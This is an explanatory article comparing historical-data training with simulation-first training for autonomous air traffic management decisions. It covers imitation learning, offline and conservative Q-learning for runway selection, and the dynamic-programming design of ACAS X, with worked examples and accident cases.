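# Historical Data or Simulation First: Training Autonomous Systems for Airspace Decisions

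## Airspace decisions and the two ways to train for them

Air traffic management is the work of moving aircraft through shared airspace safely and without needless delay. People make most of the decisions today, with help from software that predicts, warns and advises. Researchers are now building systems that learn to make some of these decisions themselves, and they must choose where the training data will come from. One source is records of past traffic, which include radar tracks, flight plans, controllers' instructions and weather. The other is a simulator, where the system directs simulated aircraft and the program calculates what happens to them.

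How much the choice matters depends on the kind of decision. The *ATM Operational Concept Document* from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, splits the prevention of collisions into strategic conflict management (planning the flow of traffic), separation provision (keeping aircraft apart) and collision avoidance (getting them out of each other's way if separation has failed). The layers differ mostly in how much time is left to act. When there is less time, mistakes are more serious and there are fewer of them to learn from.

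### Three layers of decision

Planning starts months before a flight and continues until a few hours before it. Some of it sets fixed rules for the airspace. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of eastbound aircraft flying at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The rest is traffic flow management. Managers compare the number of flights due through a sector, or block of airspace, with the number its controllers can handle, and hold some flights on the ground when there are too many. According to the *Monthly Briefing July 2025* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, the resulting delay averaged 172,298 minutes a day that month.

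A poor flow decision usually delays flights and wastes fuel, but it can also send too many aircraft into a sector, leaving the controller there to manage them. Either way, the result is visible the same day. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) reports 11.1 million flights in 2025 with an average flow delay of 2.4 minutes, or about 27 million minutes of delay in a year that can serve as feedback. The SMART tool supports flow decisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched it in September 2026 to help managers anticipate congestion and bad weather, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026), and had expanded it nationwide by November, according to *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (Broderick, 2026).

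Controllers are responsible for separation, the minimum distance that aircraft must keep from each other, and they work minutes ahead to maintain it. In cruise, the minimum is usually 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft need only one of these, and having neither is called a loss of separation. ICAO describes the work as a loop in which the controller projects the aircraft forward to spot a conflict, picks a solution, radios it to the pilots, and checks that they fly it.

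Most losses of separation lead only to a report. The best-known recent exception is the collision of an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport on January 29, 2025, which killed all 67 people on board. Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, described the last two minutes to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet when the two aircraft were about 6.5 nautical miles apart. Because of poor reception, the crew didn't hear the word "circling", which would have told them that the jet was about to change its path. They said they could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed. About 20 seconds before the impact, he asked again whether they could see it and told them to pass behind it,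 but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked that instruction.

The NTSB's finding of probable cause starts with the FAA rather than with one controller's error. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach path and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. Since 2021, airliners and helicopters near the airport had been involved in more than 15,200 separation incidents, 85 of them close calls, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. About one incident in 180 was a close call, and there was one collision. So at this layer there is plenty of data on ordinary traffic, a fair amount on minor failures, and almost none on collisions, the failures that matter most.

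Collision avoidance covers the last minute or less and uses equipment on board the aircraft. The current system, TCAS, tracks nearby aircraft by radio. It warns the pilots of traffic 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach and, 15 to 35 seconds before it, tells them to climb or descend, according to the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022). A wrong instruction can kill everyone on both aircraft, and an unnecessary one distracts the crew and makes them trust the next one less.

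The record contains far too few collisions to learn from directly. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so that is one collision every eight or nine years. A broader count from the aviation news outlet AIN (2026) is higher, with four collision-related events in 2025 and three in the previous five years combined, though only the Washington accident was fatal.

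The rules don't allow this last layer to excuse mistakes in the layer before it. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) explains that the safety calculation for separation takes no credit for collision avoidance equipment, and that the equipment must not depend on the components that provide separation. A system that learns to separate aircraft therefore has to be safe enough without TCAS.

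### What it means to learn a policy

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action. People can write one by hand, as the designers of TCAS did with its long list of if-then rules. A learning system gets its policy from examples or from trials.

Take two aircraft at the same level, both flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is heading east and the other north, and their paths cross. The eastbound aircraft is 40 miles from the crossing point and the northbound one 43. After t minutes the distance d between them is given by

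d² = (40 − 8t)² + (43 − 8t)².

The distance d is smallest after a little over five minutes, at about 2.1 miles. The separation minimum is 5 miles and the aircraft are at the same altitude, so they are in conflict in the sense of SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference. The policy has to choose among the controller's options, which are to turn one aircraft, send one up or down by 1,000 feet, or say nothing for now and look again in a few seconds.

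Imitation learning trains a policy to do what human experts did. Suppose the records contain a thousand pairs like this one, and that controllers turned the later aircraft behind the earlier one in 700 cases and changed an aircraft's level in 300. Training picks the policy that makes those choices most probable by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded situations s and actions a, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The resulting policy will mostly turn the later aircraft, because training copies the controllers' choices without evaluating whether they were good.

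In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and shifts toward the actions that earn the highest total on average. Suppose each instruction subtracts 1 point and a loss of separation subtracts 1,000. An instruction is then worth giving whenever it lowers the chance of a loss of separation by more than one in a thousand. This threshold makes the method flexible but also sensitive to errors in the trials. If the trials misrepresent how often pilots respond late, the system will give instructions at the wrong times.

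Experiments on this problem resemble the example. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to keep two aircraft apart under the 5-mile standard with as few instructions as possible. Each episode had 300 six-second steps, or half an hour of flying. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) used two routes that cross inside a circle with a 30-mile radius. The crossing angle changed at random so that the policy would not memorise one geometry. Both setups are much simpler than a busy sector.

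Offline reinforcement learning still uses a reward, but the system cannot try actions for itself. It learns from a fixed set of records, each with a situation, an action, a score and the situation that followed. In the example, it could find that level changes led to fewer follow-up instructions than turns did, and prefer them even though most controllers chose turns. It can therefore, in principle, do better than the average controller it learns from. But if no controller ever let such a pair continue without an instruction, the records contain no evidence of how that would have ended, and the system can only guess the value of giving no instruction.

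### Why the experience cannot come from live traffic

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs failures, because a new policy acts more or less at random and learns to avoid losses of separation by causing some. In the crossing-routes simulator, a near collision only removes the aircraft from the exercise, but over a real city it would endanger the people on board. The amount of practice needed would also rule out training with real aircraft: Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, put it at many thousands of hours of simulation.

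Flow management is a partial exception. One can imagine testing a new way of allotting departure slots on alternate days and accepting the delays that mistakes would cause, but the same experiment with separation would be indefensible. Live practice would also teach a system little about rare events, because a policy safe enough to use with real aircraft would hardly ever encounter one. At the collision rate that Katz and colleagues give, it could handle all the world's jets for years before a collision occurred.

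That leaves records and simulators. Records show real traffic, and there are a lot of them; Pepper and colleagues had data on more than 20 million flights, going back to 2016. But a record can't show what would have happened with a different instruction. A simulator can rerun the same five minutes with a thousand different instructions. The one that Pepper and colleagues built for the London area under Project Bluebird runs at up to 200 times real speed, so it can simulate 10,000 hours of traffic in about 50 hours. Its results are only as good as its model of pilots, aircraft and wind, and the difference between the model's behaviour and real behaviour is called the simulation gap.

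### Training is not validation

Data has two separate uses in this field, training and validation, which people often confuse. Training changes the policy, while validation gathers evidence that the policy is safe and fit for its intended use without changing it. When a developer mentions millions of recorded flights, it is worth asking whether they were used for training or validation, because evidence of one kind cannot replace the other.

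TCAS needed no training data, but it did need radar data for validation. Engineers used that data to build statistical models of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. They could then generate encounters from the models and test TCAS's rules against them. Its successor, ACAS X, needed the same sort of evidence, even though its designers computed the policy from a probabilistic model instead of writing it by hand. Katz and colleagues explain why simulation was not enough for a safety case: it can cover situations that would be dangerous or expensive to fly, but it may miss some of the complexity of real operations, so flight tests remain essential.

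Using the same flights or simulator for both training and testing can hide a policy's errors. A policy tends to perform well on the flights it learned from, so developers hold some back for testing. The problem is less obvious with simulators. If a simulated pilot always answers within five seconds, the policy will learn to rely on that and will pass tests in the same simulator, even if it would fail with pilots who take longer.

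Engineers can inspect a written rule, but the policies that reinforcement learning produces are typically opaque. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists this opacity among the obstacles to using them. Engineers therefore have to evaluate such policies mostly by watching the system work. Pepper and colleagues argue that automated tests are not enough on their own, because they cannot capture the situational judgement of trained controllers. The researchers want qualified controllers to examine the system as it runs, which is called human-in-the-loop testing.

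### Where the positions part

Some developers would train mainly on recorded operations, because records show what pilots and controllers do in practice. Others favour simulation-first training, because a simulator can supply as many emergencies as the system needs without endangering anyone. A third group would build the simulator from the records and train on both.

Three questions divide the two approaches. The first is whether the records hold enough critical events, the rare ones that decide safety, such as a near collision, a radio failure or a pilot who does not follow an instruction. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* raised the common doubt that AI would cope badly with an emergency unlike anything in past flight data. The second is whether anyone can trust a simulator about events that have hardly ever happened, since the records that might check it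 are thinnest there. The third is how much validation time simulation saves if engineers must first show that the simulator is sound and then still test the system outside it.

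## The case for learning from recorded operations

Supporters of training on recorded operations point out that the data comes from real flights. It includes actual pilot response times and weather, and the instructions that qualified controllers gave to those flights. Recorded operations therefore have no simulation gap, at least for the situations they cover.

In *Runway Configuration Assistance*, the NASA researchers Memarzadeh and Kalyanam argue for using recorded operations to train a tool that helps choose runways. Airports choose which runways to use, and in which direction, mostly so that aircraft take off and land into the wind. Any error in a mathematical model of traffic and weather would carry over into these decisions, and each airport would need its own model. Engineers would also have to write new rules by hand for each airport and revise them whenever a runway closed. Records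 of past decisions and their results, however, already exist. In *Responsible AI for Air Traffic Management* (2025), Memarzadeh, Wang and colleagues say more bluntly that the tool has to learn offline because there is no simulator of real runway operations to train it in.

Records also reflect judgement that nobody has written down as rules. Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, note that automated systems often produce answers that contradict how controllers work. They looked for this unwritten knowledge in tracks from Incheon, the main airport for Seoul. Arrivals from the west enter close to the airport, so controllers often stretch or shorten their paths to fit them in with arrivals from the south and east. The researchers trained a model on four months of tracks to predict where aircraft would go next, then checked how much weight its prediction for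 one aircraft gave to each of the others. On an evening in March 2023, the model at first put most of the weight on the aircraft directly ahead in the queue. When a controller gave a western arrival a shortcut that put it in front, much of the weight moved to that arrival.

That is only one example. Chai and colleagues admit that nobody fully understands how such weights relate to a controller's attention, and their model had no information on weather or procedures.

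Controllers should also be more willing to accept advice from a system that learns from their decisions. Renkhoff, in *Identifying Potential Conflicts and Corresponding Resolutions in the Upper Airspace*, cites research showing that controllers accept advice more readily when it matches what they would have done. But good results can also win people over. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, reports that sceptical dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted a data-driven routing aid fairly quickly once they saw what it achieved.

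### Copying the controller

To train a policy by imitation, a program first uses the records to reconstruct the aircraft's positions, levels, speeds and flight plans, and perhaps the wind, in each situation. It then pairs each situation with the instruction the controller gave. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers commonly split demonstrations into separate pairs like these so that they can use ordinary supervised learning. The pairs have to include moments when the controller gave no instruction, or the policy will never learn to withhold one.

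The loss is a number that measures how badly the policy predicts the recorded instruction. For one pair it is −log π(a | s), which is small when the policy gave that instruction a high probability and large when it gave a low one. The thousand crossing pairs from the previous section contain 700 turns and 300 level changes. A policy that gives the turn a probability of 0.9 and the level change 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76 on these pairs. With 0.7 and 0.3 the loss is 0.61, and no other split gives a lower one. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy's parameters to lower the loss, so the policy's probabilities end up close to the controllers' own proportions.

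A policy can reach a low loss without learning why controllers made their decisions. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a paper on drone control, reviews the copycat problem, in which a policy that can see its own recent history learns to repeat its last action. Runway decisions would be prone to this problem because an airport usually keeps the same configuration from one quarter-hour to the next. A policy that always predicted "no change" would score well but be useless whenever the wind shifted.

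Evidence on learning conflict resolution from real traffic is limited. Bastas and Vouros (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling of Air Traffic Controllers' Policy to Resolve Conflicts*, studied how to learn controllers' policy from data, but some of the strongest results come from controllers working in simulators rather than from recorded operations. *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* reports accuracies of 95.1% and 93.7% in predicting which aircraft a controller would move, after training on decisions controllers made in a real-time simulation. The European project JARVIS also used simulator data to train a digital assistant. Qualified controllers and students supplied the first training data between May and July 2024, according to ENAC's *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024). Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution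 with new airspace entrants* describes a test in March 2025, again in simulated traffic, in which eight experienced controllers tried out advice from a system trained on controllers' decisions.

One reason is that detailed operational data are hard to obtain. Renkhoff notes that public flight data typically leave out controllers' instructions. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), a paper on keeping small drones apart, attributes the lack of detailed data to commercial secrecy and regulatory sensitivities. Its researchers generated their training set in a simulator instead.

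### Forecasting from records

Forecasting requires less of the data than copying does, and air traffic organisations have used it for longer. NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, began giving its London staff a weekly forecast of safety events in March 2017. According to NATS's *Machine learning, Artificial Intelligence and air traffic management* (2018), the algorithms searched data from 2015 onwards for links between past events and conditions such as traffic volume, runway direction and weather. The events included level busts, where an aircraft misses the level its controller assigned, and airspace infringements, where one enters airspace without permission.

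NATS put the forecasts' accuracy at between 60% and 80%. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how common the events were. If an event happened in 70% of weeks, forecasting one every week would be 70% accurate. Acting on the forecasts also makes them harder to check. When staff respond to a warning and the week passes quietly, nobody can tell whether they prevented an event or the warning was a false alarm.

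In *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks*, Henderson, Gould and colleagues (2025) forecast controllers' workload using three months of records from London Middle Sector, with 46,570 flight paths and 116,614 instructions. They took a snapshot of the sector every three minutes in the daytime and trained a network to predict how many instructions the controller would give to the aircraft in each snapshot over the next ten minutes. The network treats aircraft as points and links any two whose ranges of flight levels overlap.

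On a held-out week of traffic, the network's prediction was off by 1.83 instructions on average. A simple rule that counts one instruction for each aircraft not yet cleared to the level at which it should leave the sector was off by 3.44. Two standard methods that looked at each aircraft separately did almost as well as the network, at 1.86 and 1.87. The network did better mainly in the busiest tenth of cases, which had 12 or more instructions. There it typically underestimated by 2.0 instructions, while the standard methods underestimated by 3.6 and 3.9. Henderson and colleagues credit their sampling, which made busy periods more common in training than they are in the records.

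A model can learn a good deal from three months of ordinary traffic about how busy a controller will be, but learning which instructions to give is harder. Henderson and colleagues describe even the number of instructions as a noisy target, because a controller can often resolve the same situation safely with several sequences of instructions.

### Learning from outcomes without new trials

A copied policy repeats bad decisions as faithfully as good ones. That is why Memarzadeh and Kalyanam use offline reinforcement learning for runways. Their method estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each record supplies a situation, an action, a reward r and the next situation s′, and training pulls Q(s, a) toward the target

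y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

The maximum runs over every action a′ available in the next situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The maximum causes errors because it includes actions that no controller took in that situation, so the network's values for them are guesses. Some guesses will be too high, and the maximum selects those, which spreads the error to the values of earlier situations. A system that could practise would try the action and lower its value after a poor result, but a system with only records cannot test the action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, treats this as the central danger of the offline method.

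This can happen with the crossing pair, under the same rewards as before. Suppose the values estimated from the records, with follow-up instructions included, are −2 for a turn and −1.5 for a level change. Leaving the pair alone would bring a penalty of about 1,000 points, because the aircraft would pass 2.1 miles apart, but no controller ever did that. The records do include many other pairs that were never going to come close, which controllers left alone without penalty. The network may therefore estimate the value of doing nothing at −0.1, making it look like the best choice.

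Conservative Q-learning, the algorithm in the NASA tool, deals with this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the actions that controllers took].

The sum covers all possible actions, so the first part grows when any action has a high value. The second part offsets this for the actions in the records. In the example, with turns in 70% of cases and level changes in 30%, the bracket comes to 2.08. If the estimated value of doing nothing falls from −0.1 to −5, the bracket shrinks to 0.84, so training tends to push that estimate down until an action that controllers used looks best. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the same methods, describes an alternative, implicit Q-learning, which never evaluates unseen actions and estimates the best result among the actions in the data. With either method, a cautious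 learner is unlikely to find the best action if it is missing from the records.

Memarzadeh and Kalyanam tested their tool on records from 2018 and 2019 at two US airports: Charlotte, which has two main configurations, and Denver, which has eleven. The tool saw the hour, the wind and whether visibility was good. Its reward went up with the number of flights handled and down with time spent taxiing, abandoned landings and changes of configuration. The researchers set aside a random fifth of the data and measured how often each method picked the same configuration as the controllers:

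| Method | Charlotte | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by supervised learning | 88.2% | 60.7% |
| Controllers' most common past choice | 81.6% | 53.7% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 77.4% | 46.9% |
| Ordinary deep Q-network, offline | 55.8% | 4.6% |

At Denver, the ordinary network, which has no protection against unseen actions, matched the controllers' choices less often than the roughly 9% expected from picking at random among eleven configurations. Conservative Q-learning agreed with the controllers less often than copying did, as expected of a method designed to improve on their decisions. It also made fewer obvious mistakes. It never recommended a runway with a tailwind of 15 knots or more at Charlotte, and did so in 0.38% of cases at Denver, while copying did so in 0.07% of cases at Charlotte and 0.7% at Denver.

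This is good evidence that the penalty keeps offline learning from going badly wrong, but much weaker evidence that the tool chooses better runways than controllers do. The researchers tuned the system, including the weight α, on agreement and tailwind violations, and tested it on the same two measures. Neither measure shows whether flights would have taxied for less time or abandoned fewer landings, the outcomes the reward was meant to improve.

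In some of the disagreements, the tool was clearly wrong. At Charlotte, the wind once swung from a light northerly to a strong southerly for 30 to 45 minutes and then swung back. The controllers kept the airport in its northern configuration because switching twice would have been inefficient. The tool chose the southern one, as controllers had done in every similar case in its training data. It had no forecast showing that the change would be brief, and the records it learned from didn't include the reason for the controllers' decision.

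Controllers also make different decisions in similar conditions. Memarzadeh and colleagues put this variation at around 50% at Denver, and one of their remedies is to correct the records. The program changes a recorded decision to match the five most similar cases if at least four of them had a different configuration and they are similar enough. This removes errors and quirks, but it could also remove some of the unwritten judgement that made the records attractive.

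### How a copied policy drifts

In imitation learning, a policy's mistakes affect what it sees next. If it turns the northbound aircraft a few degrees too little, the two aircraft end up closer than controllers usually let them get. The records hold fewer examples of what to do there, so the next instruction is more likely to be wrong too. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if a policy errs with probability e per step in the situations its teacher met, its total loss over T steps can exceed the teacher's by up to order eT².

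The bound grows with T² because, in the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and at every step the policy has a chance e of making its first mistake, after which it incurs the full penalty on every remaining step. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that adds up to 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5, which the bound rounds up to eT² = 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be eT = 0.1. Over the 300 steps of Carvell and colleagues' half-hour exercises, the bound would be 90, compared with 0.3 if mistakes had no lasting effect.

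This is a worst case, and errors in air traffic will often grow more slowly, since a weak turn five minutes before the crossing leaves time for another. But *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems that do reach the worst case, where the total error grows with the square of the task's length.

Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, is to have the expert correct the policy. It starts with a policy trained on the expert's demonstrations. The policy runs, and the expert marks what they would have done in each situation it reaches. These answers join the training data, a new policy learns from everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the final policy has an error rate of e in the situations it reaches by itself, which is a stricter test than before, its extra cost is at most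 ueT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, and with u = 1 the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1. When one mistake can spoil the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Correction should therefore help most when there are minutes to spare and least in the final seconds before a collision.

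DAgger also requires more than recorded data. The developer has to run the policy to reach the situations it handles badly, and since that can't be done in live airspace, it will almost certainly be done in a simulator.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, offer a partial defence of plain copying, which researchers call behaviour cloning. The older analysis counts wrong actions step by step. They ask instead how likely the policy is to depart from the expert at any point in an episode. If it never does, it loses nothing, and if it does, it can lose at most R, the full range of reward for the episode. For training with the log loss described above, they prove that the shortfall is at most

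8R log(2N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of complete demonstrations, N is the number of policies that training can choose from, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of steps doesn't appear. If every step can cost up to 1, then R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than its square. This holds as long as the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern ones do.

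The two results are compatible. A policy with an error rate of 0.001 per step still has up to a one-in-ten chance of going wrong somewhere in 100 steps, which again gives a bound of 10 (a tenth of 100). The results differ in how much data is needed to get the error that low. Doubling the length of episodes quadruples the number of demonstrations needed for the same accuracy under the older analysis, but only doubles it under the new one.

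It is doubtful how much of this favourable result carries over to air traffic, because it assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and controllers at Denver plainly don't. For experts who vary, with a possible penalty at every step, Foster and colleagues prove that the data needed again grows with the square of episode length, and that even expert correction cannot generally prevent this. If episodes are judged only on whether they contain a loss of separation, R is 1 and length stops mattering, even for experts who vary. But the guarantee then improves slowly, and making it ten times tighter takes about a hundred times as many demonstrations.

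The proofs also assume that some available policy matches the expert exactly. If the controllers at Charlotte were relying on a forecast that the tool did not receive, no available policy could match them exactly.

### The conflicts that never happened

Records don't show what would have happened if the controller had given a different instruction or none. This matters little for pure imitation, which only needs the controller's choice, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to estimate how much an instruction helped. Nearly every pair of converging aircraft in the records ends up safely apart, often because a controller stepped in, so a naive reader of the data would conclude that converging aircraft are harmless.

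Renkhoff, who works at the German Aerospace Center, ran into this when trying to build a set of conflicts that controllers had resolved. The data covered 13 weeks of Swedish traffic from 2016 and 2017, with 167,547 flights and, unusually for public data, the controllers' instructions. A program matched turns and level changes above 20,000 feet to instructions issued shortly before them. For each turn, it projected where the aircraft would otherwise have gone, assuming it would fly directly to the next waypoint in its flight plan and then follow the route, at the same speed and height, for up to ten minutes. For each level change, it kept the aircraft's real path over the ground but left it at its old level. If the projected flight came within 10 nautical miles and 1,200 feet of another aircraft, and the real flight stayed further away, the program counted the instruction as resolving a potential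 conflict.

Of 877 turns, 135 passed this test, as did 3,720 of 12,382 level changes. A similar study of French airspace, which Renkhoff uses for comparison, counted only sideways deviations and found 4,950 situations in 78,316 flights. That is about one for every 16 flights, compared with one turn for every 1,240 flights in Sweden. Renkhoff attributes the gap to Sweden's lighter traffic and to the French method, which didn't check whether a controller had asked for the deviation. Traffic density must explain part of the gap, but since the rates differ by a factor of nearly 80, the number of resolved conflicts in a set of records probably also depends a good deal on how the analyst defines them and estimates what would have happened otherwise.

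The Swedish data included trajectory predictions, but these often gave the wrong current position for an aircraft, so Renkhoff replaced them. The replacement method compares one aircraft's predicted path with the actual paths of all the others, even though instructions may have changed those paths too. Its horizontal threshold is also twice the usual minimum separation, so in some of the "conflicts" the aircraft would have stayed legally separated without any intervention.

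The claim that records have no simulation gap holds only for questions about what happened. To find out what an instruction achieved, Renkhoff had to build a small simulator in which aircraft fly from waypoint to waypoint at constant speed, and that simulator has its own gap.

Differences between controllers can provide part of the missing evidence. If one controller turns an aircraft eight minutes before the crossing and another waits until four minutes before, the records contain some information about how waiting affects the outcome. The variation at Denver is therefore useful to a system that learns from outcomes, although it is noise to one that copies. The comparison is fair only if the records include whatever made the controllers choose differently. If they picked an unusual runway mainly on days when something unrecorded favoured it, the data will make that runway look better than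 it is. Controllers also vary only within the range they consider safe.

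## The case for training in simulation first

In a simulator, a system can leave the crossing pair alone and observe the result, which an offline learner could only estimate. The system loses 1,000 points and lowers its estimate of the value of doing nothing. The mistake hurts nobody, and the system can repeat the encounter with a later turn, a slower pilot or a stronger wind.

Supporters of simulation-first training add that developers can choose what the system practises, such as a radio failure in every exercise. Practice is also fast. The longest training runs in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* covered about 30 million six-second steps in around 60 hours on one server. That is about 50,000 hours of flying, which a real sector would take nearly six years to produce.

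Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) give another reason in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*. They worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped to develop TCAS. They argue that engineers find it much easier to describe how aircraft behave and which outcomes are bad than to write rules that work in every encounter. They would leave the rules to a computer, which is better than a human designer at reasoning about the unlikely events that can end in a collision.

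ACAS X is the most mature product of this idea. Its designers calculated the policy instead of having a system learn it by trial and error, but the same argument applies because the policy comes from simulated consequences rather than from copying anyone's decisions.

### Why not just improve the rules?

TCAS works well when pilots follow it. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which it cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both crews comply. TCAS projects each aircraft forward in a straight line, assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds, and picks climbing or descending, whichever gives more separation. It then chooses the mildest instruction that gives enough separation. Many other rules handle noisy sensors and cases where the first instruction turns out badly.

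Those rules failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the crew that was complying, but its logic did not allow this. Engineers later added a fix for that situation, but such fixes are slow to make because changing one rule can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict.

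In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues proposed computing the logic instead. The FAA had begun the programme that became ACAS X in 2009, according to the FAA's *A Parallel Simulation Approach to ACAS X Development* (2019).

### An encounter as a decision process

The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant about the past.

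The simplest version in the 2011 report has one intruder approaching head-on, and a state consists of five variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| h | Intruder's altitude relative to one's own | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, in steps of 100 |
| ḣ₀ | Own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, in steps of 250 |
| ḣ₁ | Intruder's vertical speed | The same |
| τ | Time until the aircraft are closest horizontally | 0 to 40 seconds, in steps of 1 |
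| s_RA | Current advisory and time until the pilot responds | 23 possibilities |

Together these make about 8.7 million states. Every second, the system can issue an advisory or not. The first advisory is to climb or descend at at least 1,500 feet per minute. Later ones can raise the minimum to 2,500 or reverse the direction.

The model assigns a penalty of 1 to a near mid-air collision, defined as passing within 100 feet vertically when τ reaches zero. The penalty is 0.01 for a first advisory, 0.01 for a reversal and 0.009 for a stronger advisory, and each second without an advisory brings a reward of 0.0001. A first advisory is therefore worth giving, roughly, if it lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge that they chose these numbers somewhat arbitrarily. They then varied the penalty for an alert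 from 0 to 1 to see how much safety each level of alerting would provide.

The transition probabilities describe how the aircraft move. In this version, the pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds and to a changed one after three. Otherwise, both aircraft accelerate vertically at random, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared.

### From the Bellman equation to a table

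The best policy is the one with the lowest expected total cost. Let J_k(s) be that cost over the next k seconds, starting from state s, and let J₀ be zero everywhere. The Bellman equation gives each J from the one before:

J_k(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J_{k−1}(s′) ].

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′. The sum covers all possible next states. Dynamic programming solves this equation step by step, here by working backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest.

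A toy version shows how advisories are derived. It divides altitude into blocks and counts a near collision if the aircraft is in the intruder's block at closest approach. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its block for the next second with probability 0.5 and drifts up or down by one block with probability 0.25 each. A climb advisory carries a penalty of 0.01 and moves the aircraft up one block with probability 0.8, two blocks with probability 0.1, and not at all with probability 0.1.

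Suppose one second remains and the aircraft is one block above the intruder. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.25, the chance of drifting down into the intruder's block. Climbing has a penalty of 0.01 and removes the danger, so the best action is to climb, and the state gets a penalty of 0.01. From two blocks above, the aircraft can't drift into the intruder's block in time, so waiting has no penalty.

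With two seconds to go and the aircraft two blocks above, waiting has a 0.25 probability of leading to the state whose expected cost is 0.01, and otherwise leads to states whose expected cost is zero. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.0025, which is less than the 0.01 for an advisory. The best action is now to wait, because an advisory one second later would still be in time. From one block above, the expected cost is 0.0325 for waiting and 0.011 for climbing, so the best action is to climb immediately.

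The full calculation does this for all 8.7 million states. It took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a 263-megabyte table of the expected cost of every permitted action in every state. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos say a later version takes about ten minutes. They point out that an encounter has more possible paths than the universe has particles, but that the backward calculation accounts for every path without listing them all.

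In flight, the system only has to look up the answer. Its sensors are noisy, so it works with a probability b(s) for each state the aircraft might be in. Once a second it picks the action with the lowest value of Σ b(s) J(s, a). A small chance of being in a very dangerous state can therefore trigger an advisory even when the most likely state is safe.

### What the calculation found

Some of the resulting behaviour surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the computed policy often delays its advisory, because either aircraft may drift up or down and an early advisory might send the pilot the wrong way. TCAS has no such delay, so a policy trained to copy it would not have learned one. This is good evidence that simulation can reveal actions missing from the records.

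In one simulated encounter, the intruder climbed and then levelled off. TCAS advised a climb after 4 seconds and reversed this to a descent 10 seconds later. The aircraft passed 94 feet apart vertically. The computed policy issued no advisory until 15 seconds, when the expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb. It then advised a descent and strengthened the advisory 8 seconds later, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart.

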